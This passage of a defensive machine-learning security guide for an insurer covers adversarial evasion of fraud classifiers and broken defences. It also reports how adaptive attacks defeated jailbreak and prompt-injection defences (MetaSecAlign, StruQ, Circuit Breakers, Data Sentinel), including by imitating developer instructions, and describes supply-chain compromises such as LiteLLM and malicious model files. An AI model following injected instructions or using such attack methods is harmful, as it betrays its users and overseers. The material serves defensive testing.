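Real claims don't form two neat clouds, so the insurer can't use the formula to plan its data collection. But Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on common image datasets, and the RobustBench table supports their finding. The table's third and fourth rows come from the same work and use the same network design. Extra data raised accuracy by 8.7 points under attack and by 5.8 points on ordinary images.

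A person doesn't need to label all the extra examples. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* argues that unlabelled examples help, and the top network in the ranking used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The insurer could use its current classifier to provisionally label open claims that no handler has labelled yet, but those labels would repeat the classifier's mistakes, including any that a dishonest handler introduced. Robust training has little chance of working for burnt caravans, which have only 30 examples, so a person should continue to decide those claims.

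### Attacks built on another model

A fraudster who can't get the parameters of the insurer's model can train a substitute model on similar claims, compute adversarial examples against it and submit those to the insurer. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. Someone who has copied the insurer's classifier by training a model on its answers already has a good substitute.

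Mądry and colleagues measured how much the choice of substitute matters. They attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with adversarial examples computed by the same seven-step method on three different networks.

| Network used to compute the changes | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 50.0% |
| A separate copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

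The third attack barely lowered the target's accuracy, which was 87.3% on unaltered images. A supplier who tests only with adversarial examples made using an ordinary model could report 86% accuracy for a network that a better-informed attacker can bring down to 50% or less.

ENISA recommends choosing types of model to which adversarial examples transfer less easily. Mądry and colleagues found that using larger networks and training against stronger attacks both reduce transfer. Reducing transfer makes an attacker's substitute model less useful, but it doesn't protect the original classifier if somebody steals the model file.

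### Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

In December 2021, ENISA also listed defensive distillation as an example of a more resilient design that "may allow deep neural networks to better deal with evasion attacks", although researchers had broken the method more than five years earlier.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of on plain labels. Both networks compute their probabilities from internal scores $z$ with a formula known as softmax:

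$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers set the "temperature" $T$ to a high value, such as 100, during training and set it back to 1 when the network is in use. Suppose the second network learns to give a claim an 88% probability of "fraud". At a temperature of 100, the score for "fraud" must be 200 higher than the score for "honest". At a temperature of 1, the same difference gives "honest" a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

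*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the method resisted two known attacks. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) explained why those attacks had failed. One of the attacks worked again after the scores were made smaller again before applying softmax and two other minor changes were made. It caused the network to misclassify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit the attacker chose, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The network still made the same decisions about the same images, so defensive distillation had not removed its weaknesses.

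A month later the two researchers published stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Defensive distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time, whether or not a network used defensive distillation.

Other defences had the same problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading conference that year and circumvented seven. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for anything that stops gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

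| Kind | How it arises | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding makes the gradient missing or wrong | Replace the step with a smooth approximation, or search without gradients |
| Random gradients | The system randomly alters the input or the network | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The input passes through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit | Rewrite the computation so that the gradient stays usable |

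ENISA's advice to add random noise to inputs falls into the second group. Noise may still help a little, but it will seem to help a lot if the test doesn't average over many runs.

Gradient attacks can mislead companies that use them to test decision trees, a common choice for data such as insurance claims. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. If a gradient attack fails on an insurer's decision-tree classifier, the failure doesn't show how robust the classifier is.

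### Fitting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, can find weaknesses that even a strong standard attack misses. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the ranking, reports that testing with AutoAttack, a standard attack, gave lower robustness figures than developers had originally published in almost every case. Its researchers still invite others to submit adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

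Two entries in the ranking show why. One network adds a component to an earlier robust network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when testers also computed input changes on the earlier network and applied them to the new one. Another network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran a gradient-free attack with 30 restarts and repeated one gradient attack. For most other entries, AutoAttack's figure is the same as the best-known figure, or nearly so.

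### Training language models to refuse and to ignore instructions

Developers of language models use similar training against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers it despite its training to refuse. To prevent this, developers train the model on disguised harmful requests paired with refusals. Against prompt injection, they train it on documents that contain planted instructions, paired with answers that carry out only the user's request.

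Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke the defences around the model, also tested three defences of this kind. MetaSecAlign trains a model to ignore injected instructions while it uses tools. Its developers reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the researchers' automated search succeeded 96% of the time. An attacking model that improved by trial and error succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which has the same aim, and Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks. Many of the successful attack texts imitated instructions from the system's developers.

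The test for StruQ counted an attack as successful if the model printed a specified phrase, which is very different from stealing a customer's data. As with the defences around the model, the figures can't be used to rank these methods or to work out how often the model that the insurer rents would fail.

Nasr and colleagues compare these results with early work on images, where training on a fixed or weak set of attacks also failed. They think meaningful robustness has come only from training that searches for new attacks against the current model, as the loop of Mądry and colleagues does, and that it extends only to the kinds of attack searched for. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, written from a developer's perspective, also warns about training on a narrow set of attacks.

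Adversarial training is much harder for text than for images. Colour values can be adjusted smoothly, so seven gradient steps can find a change that fools the model. Words can't be adjusted this way, and one well-known automated attack on language models uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a single ending of about 20 tokens. Repeating that for every training example would take far too much computation, which is probably why developers prepare so many of their attacks in advance. It's also hard to decide which changes the training attacks should be allowed to make, because an attacker can write anything in a letter but can alter a photograph only slightly without being noticed.

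Training against worst-case attacks doesn't help if the attack used in training is weak. Data Sentinel, a detector for injected instructions, was trained with a min-max objective. Its developers reported that it missed almost nothing, even against some attacks designed to evade it. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. When they redirected the model from one task to another, it did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model without the detector.

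Training a model to ignore instructions in the documents it reads can also make it less useful. A repair shop's letter may legitimately say "please send the enclosed estimate to the policyholder". The assistant should mention this request in its summary, but a poorly trained model might leave it out or refuse to summarise the letter. The insurer should include such letters in its tests.

It makes sense to prefer a model with this training, but not to relax the limits on what the assistant can read and send.

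### A test protocol

Two testers who didn't build the defence could examine the insurer's classifier in about two weeks:

1. They write down which features an attacker can change, by how much, and what he knows about the model. They do this before they see any results, so that nobody can narrow the limits afterwards to improve the score.
2. They train an ordinary classifier of the same design on the same data and compare the two on unaltered claims, separately for each kind of fraud.
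3. They take 500 known frauds that the classifier catches and that were not in its training data, and attack them with full access to the model. They add steps and random restarts until the success rate stops rising. Mądry and colleagues' digit network got 93.2% right under 40 steps and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.
4. They repeat the test with an attack that uses no gradients, and with examples from both an ordinary and a robust substitute. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, also tries several kinds of limit, such as small changes to every feature and larger changes to a few.
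5. They study the defence and design an attack against it. For a language model, this step should include people as well as automated search.
6. An investigator reads a sample of the altered claims to confirm that they are still frauds which the insurer would have paid.

A claim counts as lost if any attack flips the model's decision on it. Suppose three attacks each flip 50 of the 500 claims, with no overlap. The average success rate is 10%, but a fraudster who can try all three attacks can succeed on 30% of the claims. If none of the attacks flips any claim, the true success rate for those attacks could still be as high as about 0.6%, and a better attack might succeed more often.

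To test the assistant, testers can plant instructions in 100 letters and keep rewording the ones that fail. They should count how often the assistant carries out the planted instructions and how often it mishandles ordinary letters. They also need to read the successful attacks, because Nasr and colleagues found that models that score such tests automatically can be fooled too.

The insurer will often receive a test report from a supplier instead of running the test. Several signs suggest that the test was too weak:

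| Sign in the report | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| One large step succeeds more often than many small ones | The many-step attack has poor settings, or the gradient is misleading |
| An attack without the parameters beats one with them | The defence hides the gradient; *Auto-ART* uses a difference of 0.15 as its threshold |
| The attack still fails when the limit on changes is removed | The attack itself is broken, since unlimited changes should always succeed |
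| The success rate was still rising when the test ended | The testers stopped too early |
| The test used the same attacks as the training | The result shows only that the model learned those attacks |
| The report omits accuracy on unaltered inputs | The model may be blocking or misclassifying honest ones |
| Nobody tried to break this particular defence | The result covers only attackers who don't adapt |

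The third sign is the easiest to check. The testers let the attack change every alterable feature without limit, so that it can give a blatant fraud the features of an ordinary honest claim. If the attack still can't make the classifier answer "not fraud", they should fix the attack before reporting any figures from it.

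## Vulnerable libraries, model files and suppliers

A fraudster who can't get a false claim past the classifier could attack the software it runs on instead. The insurer's data team may have written 2,000 lines of code for the classifier. That code relies on packages of code that other programmers publish for anyone to install, and nobody at the insurer has read those packages. OWASP points out that machine-learning teams also get data, models, model hosting and tools for agents from outside.

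| What the insurer takes | Example | What a compromised copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Package | The training library | Run any code with the rights of the program that loads it, and so copy the claims |
| Development tool | A program that scans code for flaws | Steal passwords from the build system |
| Base model | The encoder for the assistant's search | Run code on loading, in some file formats; carry a backdoor |
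| Adapter | A small file that adjusts a base model to insurance terms | Add a backdoor to a clean model |
| Dataset | A purchased list of repair prices | Poison what the classifier learns |
| Agent tool | A mail connector for the planned agent | Read whatever the agent sends it; return text with planted instructions |
| Hosted service | The supplier's language model | Read every question; give altered answers |

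Inventories often omit development tools because they aren't part of the finished product. But these tools run on the same machines that hold the real claims and the model's parameters.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the insurer's two systems have 150 components, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising each one in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is

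$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{150} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14%. The 0.1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A rate of 0.01% gives 1.5%, and a rate of 1% gives 78%.

The formula also wrongly assumes that components are independent, when in fact they share maintainers, publishing accounts and build tools. If all 150 came from one account with a 0.1% chance of compromise, the chance of any incident would be 0.1%, but a single compromise would give attackers all 150. The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance of an incident and understate how many components one incident can affect.

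The data team may have chosen only 20 of the 150 components. The other 130 are there because those 20 depend on them, and the team may not know their names.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords and keys.

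LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while building its releases. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed a publishing token, which the attackers used to upload their versions straight to the registry. They didn't change the public source code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as part of a campaign that had already affected several other projects and that reached another Python package, telnyx, three days later.

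Installing LiteLLM 1.82.8 was enough to start the theft. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the package included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that never use LiteLLM. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Both versions collected cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. A bug made the malware launch copies of itself without end, which exposed the attack.

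The accounts disagree about how often the versions were downloaded and how long they were available. PyPI reports over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. None of them explains the difference. An organisation that searches its own records should use the longest window, and LiteLLM tells users to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. The download counts don't show how many victims there were, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

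Many people installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. One was a tool server for agents. Such servers commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a language model to tools. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the code editor Cursor started one of the company's own MCP servers on a developer's laptop at 10:58, six minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared. The start command fetched the server's dependencies, including the new LiteLLM. The laptop froze, and the developer discovered the attack while investigating.

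The tool server was legitimate, so reviewing its publisher or its own code would not have prevented this. The insurer should install a specific version of each tool server and its dependencies, instead of letting an editor or agent fetch the newest version at every start.

Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM supply chain attack, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). So a compromised package can put a customer's confidential data at risk even if only its supplier uses that package.

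LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Mandiant to investigate and paused releases. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt system that separates the build steps. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved build system short-lived publishing tokens instead of long-lived ones. Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed a malicious version as exposed, even if the package has since been deleted.

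### Model files that run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file, and they can call almost any function, including one that starts another program. Loading a stranger's pickled model is therefore as risky as running a stranger's program, even if the user only wants the parameters.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025) disclosed two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Both were in a PyTorch format that is essentially a compressed pickle file. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in an open-source foundation's list of supply-chain attacks, says they opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. The pickle files were deliberately broken, but Python carries out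 a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious ones could run before Python reached the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and the scanner's developers improved its handling of broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an attempt to fool many people.

Safer formats, such as safetensors, hold only the names, shapes and values of a model's parameters. They contain no code, so opening such a file can't start a program unless the loading software has a bug. The insurer should require such a format wherever one is available.

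The safer format protects only the file that uses it. On 7 May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the malware was named as if it verified checksums.

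The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two automatic patterns. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their titles. GGUF is another format for storing parameters, so the name might have reassured someone who knew to avoid pickle.

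No file format stops a backdoor in a model's parameters, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers that the format stores like any others. Converting a pickled model to safetensors removes any executable code but keeps the backdoor, so a downloaded model still needs the backdoor tests that the insurer runs on its own models.

### Checks before a component goes into use

The first step is to expand the insurer's inventory into a software bill of materials that also covers models, adapters, datasets and tool servers. Besides the owner, each entry needs the source, exact version and hash, and the other components it depends on. The encoder's entry, for instance, should name its base model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for it. OWASP warns that such a list "blocks nothing" until somebody builds a check that uses it. The insurer's release system could refuse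 to install anything that isn't listed.

The next step is to pin versions. An unpinned build fetches the newest version each time it runs. A monthly build has about a 0.35% chance of running during a particular window of 2 hours and 32 minutes, a daily build has an 11% chance, and an hourly build is certain to. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's own ready-made server image pinned its packages, so its users were not affected.

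A lock file pins every package, including indirect dependencies, and records a hash for each. Pinning only the version number is weaker, because someone with a stolen token could once add a new file to an old release on PyPI. Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and that he knows of no case where an attacker had added files this way. A model's hashes have to cover its settings, tokenizer and scripts as well as its parameters, since changing any of them can alter what the model does.

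As with training data, a hash doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the hash was recorded. If the data team had created its lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, the file could have pinned the malware. PyPI therefore recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing new releases. That would have been long enough for LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked the same day. Three days might not be long enough for models. The six repositories with the copied script went online on 24 April, and HiddenLayer published its findings 13 days later.

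A signature shows who published a file, which is less useful if attackers have the publisher's token. A stronger form of signature, called an attestation, also records which build system produced the release. The malicious LiteLLM versions didn't come from the project's normal build system, so checking where they were built could have led to their rejection, provided the genuine releases already carried attestations.

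The data team should first open a new model on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or real claims. It can run the model on invented claims and record which files the model opens and whether it tries to connect to a network. If the model comes as a pickle file, the team can convert it to safetensors there and copy only the converted file off the machine. But a test that finds nothing suspicious doesn't prove that the original was harmless. For example, the malware in the fake OpenAI repository checked for signs that it was running on a test machine and tried to switch off Windows' monitoring.

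Scanners can then compare packages with lists of known flaws and search model files for suspicious instructions. McRee, who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends ModelScan and Fickling for model files, and advises a second scan just before deployment in case someone has changed a stored model. A scanner can miss code that its developers didn't anticipate, as happened with the two broken pickle files. Attackers can also break in through the scanner itself, as they did to LiteLLM through Trivy. The insurer should run the scanner under an account that can read the files but can't access publishing tokens or cloud keys.

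### Which flaws to patch first

Checks at intake don't catch flaws discovered later, and attackers now exploit such flaws faster. In a July note on advanced AI models and security, ENISA (2026) says attackers can exploit a new flaw within 15 minutes of its disclosure, and that the median time between an attacker's first access and the theft of data is 72 minutes. The 15 minutes isn't an average, only a speed attackers can reach. ENISA took both figures from an article in SecurityBrief Australia.

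ENISA cites Zero Day Clock's finding that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it is approaching zero. It also cites the security company Suzu Labs on "negative time-to-exploit", meaning that attackers have a working attack before a fix exists. Even instant patching is too late against those attacks, so the insurer has to rely on narrow access rights and isolation.

The number of flaws is growing too. One company told ENISA that it had about 80 numbered flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. It then found about 500 a day with advanced AI tools. This is only one company's experience, but a data team that patches flaws in the order they are reported could easily spend its week on flaws that attackers can't reach.

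It makes more sense to patch by exposure than by severity score alone. Suppose a scanner reports two flaws. The first scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity and is in a chart-drawing package on the isolated training server. The second scores 7.5 and is in the package that reads brokers' uploads in the portal. The second should be fixed first, because hundreds of outsiders can send files to that package. ENISA recommends two aids for such decisions. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a supplier state whether a flaw in a component affects its product. The first flaw still shouldn't wait for months, because ENISA also warns that attackers can combine minor flaws into a working attack.

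Fast patching conflicts with the waiting period. ENISA describes "inside-out" attacks, in which the attacker gets in through a trusted update or an open-source package. A company that installs every update within minutes is well protected against old flaws but badly exposed to another attack like the one on LiteLLM. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used update tools, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. The insurer could limit this exception to fixes for flaws that are listed in a public database and affect components outsiders can reach. Release notes shouldn't be enough to qualify an update, because an attacker can call a malicious version an urgent security fix.

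If the insurer can't patch immediately, it can limit the harm in other ways, such as turning off uploads in the portal for an afternoon. After patching a machine-learning package, the data team should rescore a fixed set of old claims and compare the results, because the new version may calculate slightly differently. An unnoticed shift in the scores could send hundreds of honest claims to investigators.

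### Why a flaw in a model may have no number

Security teams track flaws by CVE number, which identifies a particular flaw in a product. Scanners look up the installed versions and list the matching numbers. This works for machine-learning packages because a package has a name, a version and usually someone who can repair it. The LiteLLM malware has a similar identifier, PYSEC-2026-2. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, links that identifier to the package's name, so anyone with a bill of materials can check for it in seconds.

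The CVE system for cataloguing vulnerabilities is poorly suited to flaws in what a model has learned. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if one such flaw received a CVE number. The flaw let a T-shirt's pattern hide its wearer from two well-known image-recognition models.

The number would not lead to a patch, because nobody could say which part of the model to change. Retraining might stop that T-shirt from fooling the model but leave it vulnerable to another. There was no list of companies to warn, because nobody knew which products used the two models or the many versions derived from them. No simple scan could find the flaw either. Since every trained model they knew of could be fooled by an attacker who understood its defences, nearly every product with a model would have a number that stayed open indefinitely.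 Most of these flaws would also rate as critical, because the usual severity formula is based on a reasonable worst case, such as a car crash.

Spring and colleagues went through the rules for numbering flaws one by one, and they seemed to support giving a number to a flaw shared by a whole family of training methods. Some of their coworkers at CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, had thought such a flaw belonged in a catalogue of general weaknesses instead.

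CVE numbers do seem to work for machine-learning flaws when one company owns the whole product and can change it for everyone. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by improving the models behind it. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, which also has a CVE number, on its own servers. The numbers seem to work much less well for an open model that thousands of people have copied and altered.

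The insurer therefore learns little about its models from a clean scan. The data team should keep its own list of model flaws, with the test that demonstrates each one, the versions affected and the workaround in use. For example, an entry might record that adding two invented receipts gets a staged-accident claim past the June classifier, and that investigators now check all such claims by hand. The entry stays open until a later version passes the same test. The insurer also has to ask suppliers directly about flaws in rented models and tool servers because, according to OWASP, public reporting of such flaws is less mature than it is for ordinary software.

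### Contract terms and a way out

The insurer can't inspect its supplier's build system, so it needs the contract to give it information and some power to act. The terms should require the supplier to:

- tell the insurer within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, about a breach at the supplier or at one of its own suppliers;
- announce model changes in advance and keep the old version available for at least 30 days;
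- name the companies that handle the insurer's data and state how long each keeps it;
- provide the results of security tests, and a bill of materials for any software the insurer installs;
- return or delete the insurer's data when the contract ends, and confirm this in writing.

The second term matters because a supplier can replace a hosted model without changing its name or address. The insurer would then have tested how the assistant handles planted instructions on a model that is no longer in use. A contract can't prevent an attack, and a small customer may not get all these terms from a large supplier. If the supplier refuses to report breaches, the insurer should send it less sensitive data.

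Customers sometimes have to stop using a supplier within days, which they can do only if they have planned for it. *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, says Meta halted its work with Mercor after the breach.

The insurer should keep its own copies of the documents, system prompt and test questions, and choose a second language model in advance. Replacing the model that writes the answers may take only a few days of testing. The encoder is harder to replace because embeddings from different encoders don't match, so the insurer would have to process all 10,000 documents again. The plan should also list every token and key the supplier holds, since ending the contract doesn't revoke them.

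Twice a year, the data team can switch a test copy of the assistant to the second model, block all connections to the first supplier and ask it 200 questions typical of those from staff. The team should record how long the switch took, how many answers got worse, and which parts stopped working because they still relied on the first supplier.

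## Including machine learning in incident response and recovery

The insurer has chosen a second language model in case its assistant's supplier fails, but it can't buy a replacement for the fraud classifier trained on its own claims. Suppose an investigator notices one Friday evening that the classifier hasn't flagged a claim from a certain repair shop for weeks. She calls the IT help desk, but the engineer on duty has never heard of the classifier and doesn't know whom to contact. On Monday the data team can't tell her whether this is unusual, because nobody recorded how often the classifier normally flags that shop's claims. The logs record when the server restarted, but not which version of the model scored each claim. The classifier stays on because nobody kept an older version that the team trusts or planned how to process claims without it.

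A machine-learning system has this weakness when the organisation's cyber-resilience strategy doesn't cover it. As remedies, ENISA lists adding the system to the business continuity and disaster recovery plans, backing it up and testing the backup, and training people to speak to the public during recovery. These measures suit any software, and ENISA gives the same four examples for its separate control on detecting and responding to incidents, so the list doesn't specify which logs a model needs or what a clean copy of one consists of.

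A general plan for cyber incidents may not cover an attack on a machine-learning system. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that Australia's national crisis framework assigns a leader and a plan to each listed hazard, but that AI incidents don't fit neatly under any of those hazards. At the insurer, the help desk's instructions might cover stolen laptops and crashed servers but not a poisoned classifier, which keeps running and returns a score for every claim.

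### Normal values and alarm levels

ENISA lists the failure to define indicators of proper functioning as a weakness that contributes to poisoning, compromised components and malfunction. An indicator needs a normal range, which the insurer can work out from past results.

Suppose the classifier scores 1,200 claims each working day and normally flags 5% of them, or 60. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by chance, is

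$$\sqrt{1{,}200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 7.5$$

An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at 37 flags or fewer, or at 83 or more. Chance alone would set it off less than once a year, compared with about once a month for an alarm set at two standard deviations. Real claims are not independent, because one hailstorm can produce hundreds of them, so the data team should calculate the spread from last year's daily counts.

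This alarm would miss the investigator's repair shop. If the shop files 60 claims a month and the classifier normally flags 10% of them, losing all six flags lowers the daily total from 60 flags to 59.7. An indicator for each shop works much better, since the chance of no flags in 60 claims is $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%. With 500 shops of this size, about one a month would still trigger a false alarm by chance, which an investigator can easily check.

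| System | Indicator | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Share of each shop's claims flagged | Poisoned labels or evasion |
| Classifier | Frauds found in the random 2% of cleared claims | Evasion or a backdoor |
| Assistant | Share of answers that use one new document | A planted document |
| Assistant | Blocked attempts to contact outside addresses | An instruction in a document |
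| Agent | Messages to addresses it has not used before | Misuse of the agent |

Some indicators don't need statistics. If the assistant never has a reason to contact an outside address, a single blocked attempt should alert someone.

The comparison values should come from a period that someone has checked, and they should stay fixed until someone checks a newer one. If the system compares each week with the previous month, a handler who adds a few false labels at a time will gradually shift what it treats as normal.

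### Logs for reconstructing an answer

The logs of access rights show who changed a label or replaced a model. To investigate an incident, the insurer also needs to know what a model received and what it did:

- For each claim, the classifier's log should contain the input as the model received it, the score, the model version and the insurer's decision.
- For each question, the assistant's log should contain the user, the question, the answer, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the identifier and hash of every retrieved passage.
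- For each action, the agent's log should also contain the tool, the exact request, the result, any approval and the old value of any record it changed.

At 20 kilobytes per question and 2,000 questions a day, the assistant's log would take up about 10 gigabytes a year, so storage is cheap. Privacy is the bigger concern, because the log collects answers about injury claims that few employees are allowed to read. The insurer could store the identifiers without the text, but it would then need to keep old versions of documents to see what a deleted letter contained.

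An organisation can have the right logs and still miss an attack. In its July note, ENISA cites research by Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells detection products, which found that in 75% of breaches, logs existed that should have revealed the unusual behaviour. The signals were scattered across different tools, and nobody acted on them. At the insurer, the portal's queries, the labelling history and the model versions might be in three systems, each with a different owner. The response team needs access to all three before an incident, and a common claim number to connect the entries.

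An assessor can pick one answer from three months ago and ask the team to reconstruct how the assistant produced it. If the team can't name the documents the assistant used, the logs are inadequate.

### Steps for poisoning, leaks and agent misuse

The written steps should be specific enough for an engineer who didn't build the system.

| Step | Poisoning | Data leak | Misuse of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
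| Stop the harm | Switch to an approved older classifier or manual work; pause retraining | Close the route, for example by hiding scores or removing a file from the index | Cancel the agent's tokens and its waiting tasks |
| Keep evidence | Stop automatic deletion; copy the labels, script and model | Copy the queries and exact answers | Copy the prompt, retrieved documents and action log |
| Find the extent | List the suspect's labels and every version trained on them | List whose data came out and who received it | List every changed record and sent message |
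| Repair | Correct the labels, retrain and test | Fix the permission, or retrain without the record | Restore old values and contact recipients |
| Restart | When the new version catches the missed frauds | When the same queries reveal nothing | When the same document no longer triggers the action |

If a data scientist retrains a classifier as soon as its scores look strange, the run may overwrite evidence, and the new version will learn any false labels still in the data. Removing a leaked file from the index leaves copies in saved conversations and logs. Closing an agent's chat window may not stop tasks that are already running.

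ENISA urges defenders to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes. This makes sense for the agent. If a hostile letter makes it send ten messages a minute, stopping it after five minutes limits the damage to 50 messages, compared with 1,200 after two hours. If a handler has falsified labels over several weeks, a few minutes make no difference, so the team can take an hour to confirm its suspicion.

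The engineer on duty needs permission in advance to act within minutes. ENISA uses the term "authority gap" for the time organisations lose while a committee decides whether to approve a change. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to name an executive who is accountable for the risks of the organisation's own AI use, and to accept that internet-facing services may be briefly unavailable because of urgent repairs. The insurer's executive could let the engineer on duty switch off the agent or the classifier for up to one working day without asking anyone.

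ENISA also recommends using AI to sort alerts, with people reviewing the results. The alerts may contain text from the attacker, so a language model that sorts them is exposed to prompt injection. The model should not be able to close an alert or delete a log.

### Which versions to keep

The insurer needs more than the model file to restore its classifier. The code that turns claims into numbers may have changed since the insurer trained the model, and an old model that receives its inputs in a new order will give meaningless scores. The insurer should save each version of the classifier with its training data, input code, library versions, hashes and the score above which it flags a claim. It should also save the scores that each version gave to a fixed set of 500 claims, so the team can check that a restored copy gives the same scores.

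A version of the assistant consists of the system prompt, the index, the search settings and the name of the supplier's model. Restoring an old index can cause a new leak because it brings back last month's access lists. The assistant could then show Anna files that the head of claims has since restricted, or documents that someone has withdrawn. The team has to copy the current permissions and withdrawals into the restored index before letting staff use the assistant.

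The insurer can't keep a copy of the supplier's model. A contract that keeps the old version available for 30 days helps only if someone notices the problem within that time. After that, the fallback is the second supplier.

Backups also need protection from whoever caused the incident. The training job may add new versions, but neither it nor the data team should be able to change or delete old ones before they expire.

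### Poisoning found after 75 days

Suppose the insurer retrains the classifier on the first of each month, takes a daily snapshot of the labelled claims, and deletes snapshots and models after 60 days. A bribed handler enters his first false label on 3 March, and the investigator discovers the scheme on 17 May.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The insurer trains its last clean classifier |
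| 3 March | The handler enters his first false label |
| 1 April and 1 May | The insurer retrains on data with false labels |
| 30 April | The system deletes the March classifier |
| 17 May | The investigator discovers the scheme |

The oldest remaining snapshot, from 18 March, already contains 15 days of false labels. The insurer had deleted its last clean classifier 17 days before it learned that it needed one.

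To find out how long it should have kept its versions, let $D$ be the number of days from the start of the poisoning to its discovery, and $s$ the longest gap between two saved versions. In the worst case, the poisoning starts just before a new version, so the last clean one is already almost $s$ days old. Let $c$ be the number of days that pass after discovery before someone stops the automatic deletion. The retention period $R$ then has to satisfy

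$$R \ge D + s + c$$

With $D = 75$ and $c = 1$, the daily snapshots need 77 days and the monthly classifiers 107.

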